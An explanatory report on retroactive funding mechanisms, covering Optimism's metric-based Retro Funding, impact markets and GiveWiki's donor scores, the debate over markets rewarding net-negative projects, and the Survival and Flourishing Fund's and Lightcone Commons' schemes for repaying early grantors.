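Optimism first tried voting on metrics in the fourth round. Badgeholders chose how much weight to give 16 metrics, and a program applied their weights to about 200 projects, according to Open Source Observer's *A deeper dive on the impact metrics for Optimism Retro Funding 4* (2024). Badgeholders found this much easier and generally thought the top projects got what they deserved. But the metrics couldn't capture quality, and they worked poorly for some of the newest kinds of software.

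In 2025 voters chose between whole formulas for scoring projects. One set of formulas scored applications, the programs people use on Optimism and related networks, and another scored the tools developers use to build them. The options for applications were Superscale, which favoured large projects; Acceleratooor, which favoured fast-growing ones; and Goldilocks, which favoured steady ones. In the vote on Carl Cervone's proposal, *Retro Funding S7*, Goldilocks received 53 approvals, Superscale 36 and Acceleratooor 16.

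Open Source Observer's *S7* (2025) sets out the calculation. An application qualified if it had at least 1,000 transactions from 420 addresses on ten different days in the previous 180. The formula then used four measures:

- the value of the assets users had deposited in it
- the number of transactions
- the fees paid on those transactions
- its monthly users, counted through accounts on a social network called Farcaster.

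The program calculated three values for each measure. Adoption was the current month's figure, growth was the increase from the previous month (or zero if there was none), and retention was the lower of the two months' figures. For a project that went from 10,000 transactions to 15,000, adoption would be 15,000, growth 5,000 and retention 10,000. If it went from 15,000 to 10,000, the three values would be 10,000, zero and 10,000.

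Goldilocks gave each measure a weight of 0.25, according to thechriscen, in *Enhancing the Goldilocks Algorithm for Optimism Retro-Funding*. Adoption and growth had weights of 0.2 each, which left 0.6 for retention. The program put every reading on a scale from 0 to 1 and combined them as

score = √( (1/*n*) × Σ (*x* × *m* × *v*)² ),

where *x* is the scaled reading, *m* is the weight of the measure, *v* is the weight of adoption, growth or retention, and *n* is the number of readings, normally twelve. Each project's share of the month's money depended on its share of the total score, up to a cap.

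Voters could easily have missed two effects of the squaring. Retention had three times the weight of adoption, but because the weights were squared too, an equal reading counted nine times as much inside the square root. This kind of average also favors uneven results, although Open Source Observer wrote that it "somewhat penalizes" them. Ignoring weights, a project that scores 0.5 on each of two readings gets 0.5, while one that scores 1 and 0 gets about 0.71.

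Many transactions pass through several projects, and although Optimism had a public record of every transaction, it had to divide the credit by convention. If a user opens a wallet application that sends a trade through two exchanges, the wallet gets half the credit and each exchange gets a quarter. This rule is simple to apply, but nobody had measured how much each project contributed. Without the wallet, the user might have gone straight to an exchange or might never have traded.

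### What the formula left out

The formula rewarded activity without measuring code quality or how much users benefited, and it didn't penalise applications that harmed people. Translators and teachers had no transactions to count, so work like ethereum.cn's couldn't earn anything in this part of the programme. Thechriscen also warned that automated accounts could inflate the figures.

In the discussion of Cervone's proposal, one participant criticized the use of Farcaster, whose users might be nothing like Optimism's. The participant had opened a Farcaster account to gain access to Optimism's governance and had never used it for anything else. Cervone replied that ordinary addresses were even easier to fake, since they cost nothing and a Farcaster account cost $7, and he asked for better ideas. Another voter wanted Optimism to subtract a project's revenue from its impact, because a project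 that can charge its users needs a reward less than one that gives everything away.

The formula for developer tools is closer to what a funder of research would need, since tools, like papers, matter mainly through what other people build with them. Open Source Observer's *S7* (2025) describes a network of applications, developers and tools, in which each tool receives part of the standing of the applications that use it and of the developers who work on or discuss its code. If an application used several packages from the same team, the program usually counted them as one link, which removed the fifth round's reward for splitting work.

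A safety funder could try something similar with citations, or with the methods AI companies say they use. But software comes with machine-readable lists of the packages it depends on, while companies don't publish lists of the papers that influenced them. Even the software lists are incomplete. Open Source Observer gave no credit when someone copied code or built on their own version of it, and ideas from research papers often spread this way, without a formal link to the source.

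After one season, Optimism stopped asking its voters, called badgeholders, to choose formulas. Its *Evolution of Retro Funding in Season 8* explains that badgeholders found the choice too abstract and often picked whichever formula favoured the projects they already liked. Developers liked the monthly payments, and some trusted data more than voters' opinions. Open Source Observer took over the formulas, overseen by the Optimism Foundation, which steers the network.

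### Comparing projects before and after

By the end of 2024, after five rounds, Open Source Observer still had no data to show that retroactive funding produced better outcomes than the alternatives. Cervone's *What's been the impact of Retro Funding so far?* was the most detailed attempt to find out. He compared 315 projects from the third round with 852 that had never received retroactive funding. He used public code changes to count developers, treating anyone active on more than ten days in a month as full-time. Over a year, the number of developers grew by 13.9% in the third-round projects and fell by 0.4% in the others.

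Cervone warned that this didn't prove the payments had caused the difference, and his own figures support this warning. Optimism had never paid the 176 projects that were applying for the first time in the fourth round, yet their developer numbers had grown by 18%, faster than those of the funded projects. The simplest explanation is that growing projects are more likely to apply. Part of the 18% may also be illusory, because more than 50 projects made their code public to qualify, which makes their earlier activity hard to measure.

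Some of the new applicants may also have hired developers because they hoped to be paid. In that case the programme did cause some of their growth, and comparing funded projects with unfunded ones would hide it. A retroactive payment can't cause the work it rewards, but it can fund the recipient's next project and persuade other people that good work will pay. Optimism could have measured the first effect by paying a random half of the projects that barely qualified. To measure the second, it would have had to promise rewards in some randomly chosen fields and not in others, then see what people built.

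The newly public code is the clearest sign that the prospect of payment changed behaviour. Optimism had made open code a condition of the fourth round, and people complied within weeks. But some of them had launched their software months or years before, and Cervone worried that they might hide the code again after the round. Safety researchers would probably respond just as quickly to a clear condition such as publishing their data, which is much easier than producing better research.

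In the first half of 2025, Optimism aimed to increase the assets deposited on its family of networks. Deposits in the applications that had sought funding rose by about $800 million, or 21%, between January and June. But two large projects, Uniswap and Morpho, accounted for more than $1 billion of new deposits, and without them the total would have fallen by $235 million. Other programmes were also paying people to make deposits during this period, and some of the money had only moved from unfunded applications to funded ones.

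Open Source Observer and the Foundation then reviewed all the season's spending. Optimism's *S7 ROI Summary & Learnings* found the return on retroactive funding "unclear" and noted that none of the evaluations had included the cost of running the programmes. The finding is more credible because Open Source Observer had built the formulas it was helping to assess and so had some reason to be generous.

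The uncertainty had already affected the budget. In July 2025 the Optimism Budget Board's *Budget Board Proposal for Retro Funding for Season 8* first suggested 87 million OP for the coming year. GFX Labs, a company active in Optimism's governance, put the cost at $47 million and wanted the board to show that this was better than destroying the tokens. The board cut its proposal to 20 million OP for one season, and finally to 5 million, less than a third of the 16 million budgeted for the season before. Developer tools would get 3.65 million and applications up to 1.35 million. At the token price GFX Labs used, the 5 million OP was worth about $2.7 million.

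The board blamed the weak cryptocurrency market and the lack of proof that the programme worked. A Foundation contributor, writing in a personal capacity, had argued for the 5 million figure partly because rewards for past work are hard to connect to later results. Ordinary grants would have had some of the same measurement problems, but their supporters could at least point to work the money had paid for.

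### The pause

In January 2026 the Foundation announced that it would pause retroactive funding for at least 12 months. According to Optimism's *Season 9* (2026), the Foundation wanted to focus on large business customers and its core software, and had found it inefficient to coordinate many separate teams. It did not claim that voters or formulas had rewarded the wrong projects, so the pause is weak evidence about whether retroactive judgment works. About 775 million of the 859 million OP set aside for the programme remained, and the Foundation said it might propose using some or all of the remainder for something else.

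GFX Labs agreed with the pause, but in its reply to Optimism's *Guide to Season 9* (2026) it complained about how the Foundation ran a different grants programme, whose goals kept changing even while applications were under way. Gonzalez (2026), in *Governance Review #81*, called the new approach pragmatic but thought it left less room for experiments and community participation. He also reported that one ETH was worth about 4,580 OP when Optimism set its budgets in mid-2025 and about 11,000 OP by the end of the season. Anyone counting on a fixed number of OP had therefore lost more than half its value in ETH, however good their work was.

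In June 2026 the Foundation paused the Citizens' House indefinitely, which removed the body that had judged the projects. Optimism's *Governance Update #12* cites low and falling participation, and announces a plan to put the Foundation in charge of the treasury. One participant congratulated Optimism on "officially killing the DAO" (an organisation that its members run by voting). Another feared that, without a chamber where each person had one vote, the largest token holders would gradually take control.

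Later that summer, token holders approved a new fund of 546.9 million OP for the Foundation to spend on partnerships and incentives. The money came from a reserve for gifts to users, not the one for retroactive funding. According to Optimism's *Re-designating the User Airdrop Allocation as the Strategic Ecosystem Fund*, the Foundation will judge the spending by deposits and growth in business customers, and will keep the terms of individual deals private. As of early December 2026, the Foundation does not appear to have announced a restart of retroactive funding.

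Optimism stopped paying with about 90% of the reserve unspent, so setting money aside for future rewards did not guarantee that anyone would receive them. A developer who relied on the programme and began a three-year project in early 2023 would have finished just as it closed. Much AI safety research takes more than three years to prove useful.

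## AI Safety Impact Markets and the incentive to fund harmful projects

Dawn Drescher, a software engineer, left a well-paid job to work on impact markets. Unlike Optimism, which had a large reserve for rewards but no investors, she had a detailed plan for investors but struggled to find anyone to pay the rewards.

Under the plan in Drescher's *Toward Impact Markets* (2022), retro funders would say what kinds of results they wanted, contracts would divide the credit for each project, and an auction site would help investors find buyers. In an invented example, a bednet charity first checks that a retro funder still wants more distributions, then divides the credit with its local partner and a venture capital firm that provides funding.

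Drescher estimated that retro funders would get five to ten times as much for their money by not paying for failures. But as in Alexander's malaria example, most of that saving disappears unless investors choose better than the funder would have. A later model, which left out rare disasters, gave an overall efficiency gain of 60 to 11,000 times. In *A Fresh FAQ on GiveWiki and Impact Markets Generally*, Drescher (2023) did not greatly trust this model, because multiplying many guesses together easily produces a huge number.

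### From certificates to donor scores

Drescher and two colleagues began in 2022 with a prize contest for posts on the EA Forum. After months of looking, they had interested only two retro funders, one of them Alexander. Both soon lost most of their money, which had come from the Future Fund, the charitable arm of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Founders were reluctant too, since they had to list their contributors and promise never to sell an overlapping claim, with no strong assurance of payment. Working out how to trade certificates legally, even among wealthy Americans, could have cost more than $100,000 in lawyers' fees.

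In 2023 the team dropped certificates and scored donors instead. On its site, AI Safety Impact Markets (later GiveWiki), donors registered their gifts to projects. When a project ended, evaluators scored it and a formula divided the credit among its donors, with more for those who had given earlier or given more:

donor score = Σ (donor's share of the credit × project's score).

In an example from *AI Safety Impact Markets (now GiveWiki)*, evaluators give 200 points to a project called Antiviral Algae. Alex donated to it first, and Ash donated the most. If the formula gave Ash 45% of the credit and Alex 35%, Ash would receive 90 points and Alex 70. Their later donations would count for more in the site's ranking of projects. People without time for research could follow that ranking.

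High scorers gained influence and might win a prize or a budget from a large funder, but they owned nothing they could sell. Linsefors, who had argued for reviving the impact purchase in 2020, asked whether this was still an impact market. Drescher suggested calling the current version an "impact aggregator". The team hoped to add play-money credits later and eventually let people trade them for dollars, like carbon credits.

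The amount of money that donors might allocate using the ranking grew quickly. In May, *Play Regrantor* (Drescher and Colbourn, 2023) reported about $200,000 in budgets from interested donors, none of it committed. Greg Colbourn firmly promised another $50,000 for projects seeking a moratorium on artificial general intelligence. The total rose to $391,000 from 38 donors, then to $614,401 from about 50, and passed $700,000 by the end of the year. But *Regrant up to $600,000 to AI Safety Projects with GiveWiki* estimated that a donor who registered their gifts would probably move less than 10% of the money. Only 14 users were trying to influence the recommendations at that point, and the team doesn't appear to have published a figure for the money it moved.

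The team recruited ten outside evaluators for its third round, described in *The Top AI Safety Bets for 2023*, but some of them did not have time. They were meant to score individual papers, events and videos, but only two items received more than two evaluations. One evaluator estimated that a social event at a machine learning conference had done about 300 times as much good as a video version of a blog post about AI takeover. The team discarded the scores for individual items and used the evaluators' overall credits for 21 projects, which ranged from 96 to 1,768. The evaluators' comments were probably more useful to the people who had done the work. For example, one evaluator liked a website of AI safety research ideas but had never heard of anyone working on an idea they found there.

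AI Safety Events came second with 1,457 credits but didn't make the top recommendations, because the site had too little data on its donors. *The GiveWiki's Top Picks in AI Safety for the Giving Season* named FAR AI, the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance and the Alignment Research Center, which all owed their positions largely to grants from established funds. Only 36 of the 220 donors on the site had supplied their own records, and most of the data came from public lists of grants. The scores therefore mostly showed newcomers what professional grantmakers had already chosen, although they were meant to identify donors with unusual foresight.

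In 2024 Drescher said it had been very hard to find donors or grantmakers who wanted to use the system. Most of the grantmakers the team knew had lost their funding, others wanted to wait until the system was mature, and many small donors could find good projects without it. The team planned to keep the site running and wait until funders had more money than they could easily place.

### Why a harmful project can be a good investment

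The best-known objection to impact markets came in June 2022, while the team's first contest was still running. In *Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects*, Owen Cotton-Barratt and a forum user called Ofer argued that certificates reward success without penalizing anyone for harm. Cotton-Barratt had bought certificates in the 2015 trial and was drafting rules for them with Drescher. He and Ofer thought Ryan Carey, who had sold shares in EA Melbourne in that trial, was probably the first to notice the problem.

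Suppose a project has equal chances of doing $1 million of good and $3 million of harm, and a retroactive funder pays the full value of any success.

| Outcome | Chance | Value of the project | Payment for the certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 50% | $1 million | $1 million |
| Harm | 50% | −$3 million | nothing |
| Average | | −$1 million | $500,000 |

If the project costs $200,000, an investor who buys the whole certificate expects to make $300,000, even though everyone agrees that the project does more harm than good on average. Raising the possible harm to $3 billion wouldn't change the price. If *V* is the project's final value, the certificate pays *V* when *V* is positive and zero otherwise, so its average payment is at least the project's average value. The gap between the two grows as the range of outcomes widens. A project certain to do $400,000 of good at the same cost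 would be worth less to the investor than this harmful one.

Drescher had already described this problem and called it "distribution mismatch". It matters little for a project that can at worst waste money, such as a podcast. Ofer and Cotton-Barratt feared it most in work on risks from technology and in efforts to build the effective altruism movement. A researcher might publish an insight that helps companies build dangerous AI sooner. A campaign might give politicians a bad first impression of AI safety, or a virology experiment meant to prevent a pandemic might cause one. These harms are hard to undo and may not appear until long after an investor has sold.

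Markets that reward too many kinds of public good may also harm AI safety. A commenter on *Being an individual alignment grantmaker* who had designed such mechanisms expected current designs to make the problem of controlling AI worse. These designs are meant to fund things everyone can use, such as open research and software, and much AI progress takes that form.

Ofer went further and argued that most projects with a substantial chance of preventing an existential catastrophe also have a substantial chance of causing one. Drescher found this opinion unusual, since few forum posts could cause harm in any obvious way. Drescher is probably right about the average post, but investors in a market like this would look for extreme outcomes, so the average post is a poor guide to what they would fund.

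### Paying no more than the ex ante value

Drescher's main defence was a rule that retro funders should never value a project above its ex ante value, however well it turned out. The project in the table had an ex ante value of minus $1 million, so its certificate would earn nothing even if the project succeeded, and no investor would buy it.

Taken literally, the rule would also stop investors from backing good but risky projects. The earlier $10,000 project, with a 20% chance of producing $60,000 of value, is worth $12,000 in advance. If the funder pays at most $12,000 for a success and nothing for a failure, investors get back an average of $2,400 on their $10,000. A milder rule would work better, in which the funder refuses to pay for anything that looked harmful in advance and pays the full price for other successes.

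Even the milder rule requires funders to estimate the original odds, and they would do so after learning that the project had succeeded. Ofer and Cotton-Barratt expected hindsight bias to make successful projects look safer than they had been. In the table's example, the project would seem worthwhile only if a funder remembered the 50% chance of success as more than 75%. If the possible harm were only $1.2 million, remembering the chance as 55% would be enough.

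One supporter replied that a retroactive funder knows everything an ordinary funder knows and more, and can guard against a bias it has been warned about. This is reasonable when people agree on what the risks were. Ofer doubted that they would agree in AI safety, and asked whether founding OpenAI or Anthropic had been a good bet at the time. Capable people still disagree about that, despite years of further evidence.

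The rule also fails if a single buyer ignores it. A certificate is worth whatever the most generous future buyer will pay, so careful funders can't lower its price by refusing to buy. Suppose nine funders would reject the project in the table, but investors see a 50% chance that a tenth funder would pay $1 million for a success. The certificate then has an expected value of $250,000, still more than the project costs. Ofer imagined a company like OpenAI selling certificates at its founding. If investors saw a 10% chance that someone would later pay $1 billion for the certificates, the certificates could be worth $100 million immediately, even if everyone thought the company would do more harm than good.

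An open market can't prevent such a buyer from joining. Ofer and Cotton-Barratt also expected simple advice, such as "buy whatever impact you like", to spread more easily than Drescher's rule. If investors could profit from recruiting new retroactive funders, they would have little reason to recruit careful ones.

Drescher's team answered that anyone with money and a large Twitter following could already promise rewards for dangerous work. The team also thought few investors would risk much on a project unless a known funder had expressed interest in that kind of work. The Manifund rounds support the second point, since investors were scarce even when the organisers named the buyers. But investors' caution would offer less protection if impact markets succeeded and many rich buyers joined. Drescher had once suggested that AI companies could use windfall profits to reward earlier safety work,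 and later conceded that nothing would stop a company from rewarding anyone it liked.

### Excluding risky projects

The team could exclude projects from its own site, delete any certificate, or shut down the whole site, which ran on a single server. It offered Ofer and Cotton-Barratt places on a committee to screen projects. It preferred finished texts, such as papers and articles, to outreach campaigns and whole organisations. Drescher compared the site to a bazaar that only has to be less convenient for thieves than the places where they already sell stolen goods.

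Ofer thought the comparison failed because large-scale retroactive funding for work on these risks didn't yet exist. Such funding would tempt ordinary researchers and investors with a new reward, rather than attract thieves from another bazaar. A successful site might also inspire competitors with weaker rules.

Screening works better if the organisers also choose the buyers, as Alexander and Manifund did in their rounds, because they can keep careless buyers off that platform. However, the organisers still have to recognise harmful projects. The team thought Alexei Turchin's *The future of nuclear war* might be the riskiest entry in its 2022 contest, because its speculation could give ideas to people who wanted to cause harm, but that it could also be the most valuable.

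Ofer and Cotton-Barratt also worried about the organisers' own incentives. If a market did great good, its founders might sell the credit for creating it, but they would owe nothing if it did great harm. The two critics therefore wanted funders to pay for work on impact markets only in advance and to promise never to buy credit for it. The team replied that it would never enter its own certificates in a contest it was judging, and that it was open to keeping them out of other contests too. Shutting down a market would still be hard once investors had put money into it, because closing it would make their certificates worthless.

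### Keeping profits in charity

Manifund's 2024 round paid investors in charitable dollars, and its 2026 design also limits profits to charity, so investors can't get rich from a dangerous project. An investor who spends $200,000 on the project in the table expects to have $500,000 to give away afterwards. The extra $300,000 for charity doesn't make up for $1 million of expected harm, so someone who cares about both and knows the odds won't invest.

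But investors still profit if a project succeeds and don't pay if it causes harm. An investor may fund a harmful project to get a bigger budget for a cause they care about more, or because they misjudge the risk. Drescher's donor scores have a similar limit, because some donors may care more about a higher rank than about harm they will never have to pay for. Restricting profits therefore helps most when investors are already careful and share the funder's values.

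### Making investors pay for harm

Several commenters on the 2022 post wanted certificates to cost their owners money when a project did harm. Ofer showed why short selling wouldn't achieve this. If a harmful project has a 10% chance of turning out well and fetching $1 million, its certificate is worth $100,000. A sceptic who shorts it for less will lose money on average, even if they are right about the harm, because the expected payment is $100,000.

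Another proposal was to require a deposit that a retro funder could destroy if the project did harm. Investors in the table's example expect to make $300,000, so a $600,000 deposit, lost half the time, would cancel their expected profit. Organisers could start with small deposits and raise them until few harmful projects remained. Larger deposits would also drive away good projects that carry some risk. Someone would have to decide the right amount for each project in advance, and an impact market was supposed to leave that kind of work to investors.

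Insurance would move that job to companies that specialise in it. Each seller would buy a policy that paid for any harm a trusted board later found. An insurer would charge at least $1.5 million to cover the project in the table, far more than the certificate's expected payment of $500,000, so the project would not go ahead. Drescher liked this idea very much. However, the seller must buy the policy before starting, because otherwise someone could try many dangerous projects and offer only the successful ones for sale. Few people are thinking about selling their impact at that stage.

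Both methods need someone who can recognise the harm and an owner with enough money to pay for it. They could work for a failed outreach campaign, but no investor could cover the cost of a pandemic, and after an existential catastrophe nobody would be left to collect the money. One commenter also distrusted any market price for such risks, because the most extreme bidder sets the price in an auction. Bidders who are often wrong eventually go bankrupt, but a single mistake could cause a catastrophe before then.

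### Ordinary grants and startups

Ordinary grants can also fund harmful projects, as Ofer and Cotton-Barratt acknowledged. If ten funders each have an independent 5% chance of mistaking a harmful project for a good one, the chance that at least one will support it is about 40%. Decision theorists call this the unilateralist's curse, where the most optimistic person determines the outcome because anyone in the group can act alone.

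A grant requires at least one funder to believe that a project is good, but a market adds the further danger that investors may back a project when nobody believes this. They may do so because a lucky result might impress a later buyer, or because they expect a later buyer to be careless. A market with one careful buyer could still be safer than many independent grantmakers, but only if everybody knows that no other buyer will appear.

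Austin Chen, who later helped run Manifund's rounds, thought the critics were holding charity to a stricter standard than business. Startup investors also profit from success and can lose only their stake, and Chen expected buyers who wanted to do good to produce better results than buyers who wanted profit. Another commenter noted that the law limits investors' losses on purpose, because otherwise too few people would start companies. One reply was that startups usually grow if their work is useful and close if it isn't, and the people they harm can sue. Those checks are weaker for a single paper or campaign that does lasting damage without growing.

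Ofer also asked what would happen if funders set aside $10 million to buy certificates in five years, with no safeguards. That money would otherwise have paid for projects the funders considered good in advance. The market would instead support projects no funder had wanted, because they might turn out well, and Ofer tentatively expected this to do harm on balance. The argument depends on why funders reject projects. Alexander turned down some in 2024 because he lacked the expertise to assess them, and investors could have helped with those. But if funders had rejected a project because it was dangerous, an investor who paid for it anyway would have undone the only safeguard that worked.

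### Supporters' views and the evidence so far

Alexander continued to favour a trial. In a July 2022 post on Astral Codex Ten, he wrote that a certificate round was starting to look possible, and the EA Forum version of the post linked to the objection. He then chose forecasting for the first test, a field where projects had little potential to cause a catastrophe. In 2024 the organisers planned to screen out applications that risked severe harm.

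Drescher's team called the risks real but thought it would be misguided to abandon impact markets because of them, noting that prize contests had long rewarded uncertain work without routinely causing catastrophes. By 2023 Drescher considered the worst outcomes highly unlikely and was confident that moderators could prevent them on the team's own site. Ofer and Cotton-Barratt were less sure of their position than their title suggests. They described their view as "non-robustly net-negative", meaning that further evidence could easily change it, and thought impact markets could have very high potential if someone solved the problem.

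One early supporter had argued that people could warn retro funders about bad projects and adjust the market as they learned. He changed sides during the debate, after Ofer asked him to imagine a post with a brilliant insight about building AI faster. Its author would earn a reward if the post turned out well but face no penalty if it turned out disastrously. The former supporter suggested that founders might have to announce their plans before starting, so that retro funders could object in time.

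No one appears to have documented a seriously harmful project that investors funded because they hoped to sell its certificate. This is only weak evidence that impact markets are safe, because the trials so far were small, the organisers usually screened the projects or limited the buyers, and few projects could have done much damage. Nobody has run a large open market for AI safety certificates.

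Drescher's evaluators came closest to judging whether AI safety work had done harm. Under their guidelines, they were supposed to say how much they would pay to undo a harmful project, so in principle a bad verdict could have lowered its donors' scores. In the 2023 round, one evaluator worried that a paper on training language models to write better code had done harm by advancing AI capabilities. Another feared that talking publicly about futures with extreme suffering, as one documentary did, could easily backfire. All 21 projects still received positive credits.

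## Repaying early grantors at the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone Commons

Drescher wanted donors with good records to gain influence over other people's money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) does something similar. It lets about 40 people, called speculators, make quick "speculation grants", and later adjusts each speculator's budget according to what a panel thinks of the organisations they funded. The money comes from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, who gives mostly to work on advanced AI.

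SFF describes a speculator's budget as an entry in a spreadsheet that represents how much it plans to listen to that person's suggestions, so speculators own nothing they could sell or keep. By February 2025 the budgets totalled about $20 million, up from $4 million at the start, and a typical speculator had $400,000. A speculator can approve a grant within a week of the application, while a full funding round takes SFF six to eight months.

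In the full round, panel members called recommenders estimate how much good each additional dollar would do at each organisation. Tallinn decides how much weight to give each recommender, and software turns their estimates into suggested grants. If a speculator has already given an organisation $50,000 and the round recommends $200,000, the organisation receives another $150,000. If the round recommends only $30,000, the organisation keeps the $50,000 and gets nothing more.

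### How SFF adjusts the budgets

For each early grant, SFF records an "impact future", a note that the speculator's budget will change once the panel has judged the grant. The software counts the most valuable dollar in the round as worth $1 and measures every other dollar against it. In SFF's example, a speculator called Alice gives $50,000 of her $200,000 budget to the Beta Institute. The panel's estimates imply that this grant was worth $33,000, or 66 cents per dollar.

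Tallinn then chooses a pot of money for all the early grants in the round, and each grant earns a share in proportion to its value:

settlement = *v* × *S* / Σ*v*,

where *v* is the value of the grant, *S* is the pot and Σ*v* is the value of all the early grants together. In the example, the pot is three times the total value. Alice's grant therefore settles at $99,000, and her budget becomes $200,000 − $50,000 + $99,000 = $249,000.

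Suppose the only other speculator, Bob, also gave away $50,000, and the panel valued his grant at $11,000. The table shows what each would get back from pots of different sizes.

| Tallinn's pot | Added to Alice's budget | Added to Bob's budget | Change in the two budgets together |
|---|---|---|---|
| $44,000 | $33,000 | $11,000 | −$56,000 |
| $100,000 | $75,000 | $25,000 | none |
| $132,000 | $99,000 | $33,000 | +$32,000 |

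Alice chose equally well in every row, but she loses a third of what she gave in the first row and nearly doubles it in the last. A speculator's budget therefore depends on Tallinn's generosity and the other speculators' choices as well as the speculator's own judgment. The whole programme grew from $4 million to $20 million, which shows that Tallinn wanted more of these grants but isn't evidence that they worked.

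### The share of a full round

SFF (2024) expected to distribute $19.86 million in connection with that year's round. Speculators had already given out $4.84 million of this, or 24%. In the next round, SFF (2025) expected to distribute $34.92 million, and speculators had already given out $6.74 million of it, or 19%. The share rises to 22% if it includes speculation grants that SFF had approved but not yet paid. By comparison, investors in Manifund's 2024 certificate round put in about $50,000.

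In 2024, speculators gave seven of the listed organisations more than the panel later recommended. The largest gap was for a laboratory at the Australian National University that studies machine intelligence and ethics, which received $480,000, but the panel recommended $32,000. In 2025, this happened with seven of the 88 listed recommendations.

The lists seem to leave out the speculators' worst results, so these figures probably make them look more accurate than they are. The seven gaps in each year add up to the entire amount that SFF reports as given in excess of recommendations, $0.85 million in 2024 and $0.59 million in 2025. Early grants to organisations that then got no recommendation would have increased those totals, so SFF either had no such cases or didn't count them. It more likely didn't count them, since almost every application the panel considers has already won a speculation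 grant, and panels seldom like every application. An outsider therefore can't calculate how often speculators and panels agree.

A low recommendation can also reflect funding from elsewhere rather than the panel's opinion of the work. In the second half of 2023, speculators gave $885,000 to SERI MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers, and SFF (2023) later recommended only $48,000. But Lightspeed Grants, another programme funded mainly by Tallinn, had already recommended almost $300,000, and the SFF panel took that into account to avoid giving too much. A year later, SFF recommended $639,000 for the programme, by then called MATS Research.

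### Why funders wait for each other

Suppose a small funder has $50,000 and is choosing between two equally good projects that each need that amount. There is an 80% chance that a large funder will pay for the first project in six months, but nobody else is likely to pay for the second. If the small funder pays for the first, it will only save the large funder $50,000 four times out of five. It does better to pay for the second and leave the first to the large funder. When several funders reason this way about the same popular project, they all wait, and the staff may have found other jobs by the time one of them pays.

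If the large funder repays early supporters, the small funder can pay for the first project immediately. It gets its $50,000 back four times out of five and can then support the second project. Repayment adds no money to charity, because the large funder would otherwise have spent the $50,000 on something else. But the first project starts six months sooner, and the small funder loses nothing by moving first unless the large funder turns the project down.

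The second project is worse off, because it now has to wait and has a one-in-five chance of getting nothing. Repayment gives funders a reason to prefer popular projects, so they stop avoiding them. This works well if the popular projects are also the urgent ones, but it does little for good work that later judges are unlikely to appreciate.

At SFF, Tallinn funds both the early grant and the later one, so repayment mainly stops his own advisers from waiting for each other. If a foundation outside SFF later supports the same organisation, that foundation has no obligation to repay the speculator.

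### Lightcone Commons

Lightcone Commons, which opened in July 2026, extends the idea to several funders. Its founder, Oliver Habryka, sold shares in his party organising during the 2015 impact purchase and later helped design SFF's speculation grants. He now runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind the discussion site LessWrong.

Habryka (2026), in *Lightcone Commons*, expected the first round to distribute $15 million to $25 million. His tentative list of funders included:

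- $10 million from Tallinn, if others gave at least as much
- about $5 million from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who has given over $1 billion through Coefficient Giving
- at least $5 million from two anonymous donors
- about $2 million each from the Long-Term Future Fund and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund
- about $300,000 from two smaller donors.

Funders rank the projects they want to support or the evaluators whose choices they are willing to follow. The evaluators for the first round included Habryka and Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI. Katja Grace, who ran the 2015 trial with Christiano, agreed to join for later rounds.

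When two funders want to support the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their total budgets. Suppose a funder with $10 million would fund a project up to $100,000, and one with $5 million would fund it up to $150,000. They share the first $100,000 two to one, so the larger funder pays about $66,700 and the smaller about $33,300. The smaller funder then pays the last $50,000 alone.

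This reduces the reward for waiting, since a funder who admits to liking a project automatically pays part of its cost. But the larger funder could still save $66,700 by pretending not to care about the project. Habryka's rules let everyone respond when another funder changes its choices, and the round closes only when all the funders approve the result. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Zvi Mowshowitz admits that people could game the method somewhat but thinks others would easily notice. He is probably right about eight funders who mostly know each other. Gaming would be harder to notice among the many new donors he expects once staff at Anthropic and OpenAI can sell their shares.

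A funder can also give someone a budget for immediate grants, much like an SFF speculator's. If one of these direct grantors gives a project $10,000, the first $10,000 that the next round allocates to the project goes back into the grantor's budget. If the round awards the project $70,000, the project therefore receives another $60,000. The grantor has insured the project against rejection, and the funders who back it in the round share the repayment.

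Habryka planned to announce the first grants by 23 October. Lightcone Commons' *An end-to-end platform for ambitious philanthropy* says the first round was complete by mid-November. That round was probably a weak test of repayment, because Habryka had said that direct grants would be limited at first. He hoped that in later rounds most successful applicants would receive some money within two weeks of applying.

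### Restoring a budget or enlarging it

Lightcone Commons automatically restores only the amount a successful grantor gave, whereas SFF's formula can enlarge a speculator's budget without a separate decision about that speculator. Habryka encourages but doesn't require Lightcone Commons funders to enlarge the budgets of grantors whose choices look especially good and to partly repay those whose projects narrowly missed the cut.

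If funders only restore budgets, even a good grantor eventually runs out of money. Suppose a good grantor starts with $100,000, gives all of it away before each quarterly round, and is repaid 80% each time. After four rounds, about $41,000 is left. A cautious grantor who is repaid 95% each time still has about $81,000. Grantors who want to keep their budgets should therefore choose projects that the evaluators are almost certain to approve, which are the ones that least need someone with unusual judgment.

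Enlarging grantors' budgets can reward them for taking risks, but SFF's formula limits the reward. No dollar can count for more than $1 before Tallinn's pot is shared out, so in Alice's round a grant could earn at most three times its cost. To break even on average, she would need at least a one-in-three chance of a top rating, however brilliant the project might turn out to be. Grantors also have to choose before they know how large the pot will be.

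Some speculators may not care much about breaking even. SFF says they are free to spend their budgets on work the panel is unlikely to value, and the lists suggest that some do. In 2024 speculators gave the Mathematical Metaphysics Institute $260,000, and the panel recommended $53,000. They gave it another $235,000 before the 2025 round, in which a mostly different panel recommended $85,000. The speculators may have seen something that both panels missed or made the same mistake twice, but the settlement is the same in either case.

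### A second opinion within months

Repayment gives grantors feedback much faster than most research can produce results. For SFF's main round in 2026, speculators could approve grants until 6 May, and the panel's recommendations were due in September. Lightcone Commons allowed two months between its first application deadline and its decisions. In that time a new organisation might hire someone or publish an early result, but it could hardly show that it had made AI safer.

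The panel therefore mostly judges the same plans the speculator saw, often from the same application, and it too has to predict what further money would achieve. So the settlement is a second opinion rather than a retroactive judgment. The panel can correct a speculator who was careless or was taken in by a good pitch, but not a mistake they both make.

Speculators and recommenders may well share views, because they are often the same people. Four of the six recommenders whom SFF named in 2024 also appeared on its list of speculators the following February, as did five of the nine it named in 2025. SFF removes a speculator's own ratings when it settles that person's grants, which prevents the most obvious abuse but doesn't make the rest of the panel independent.

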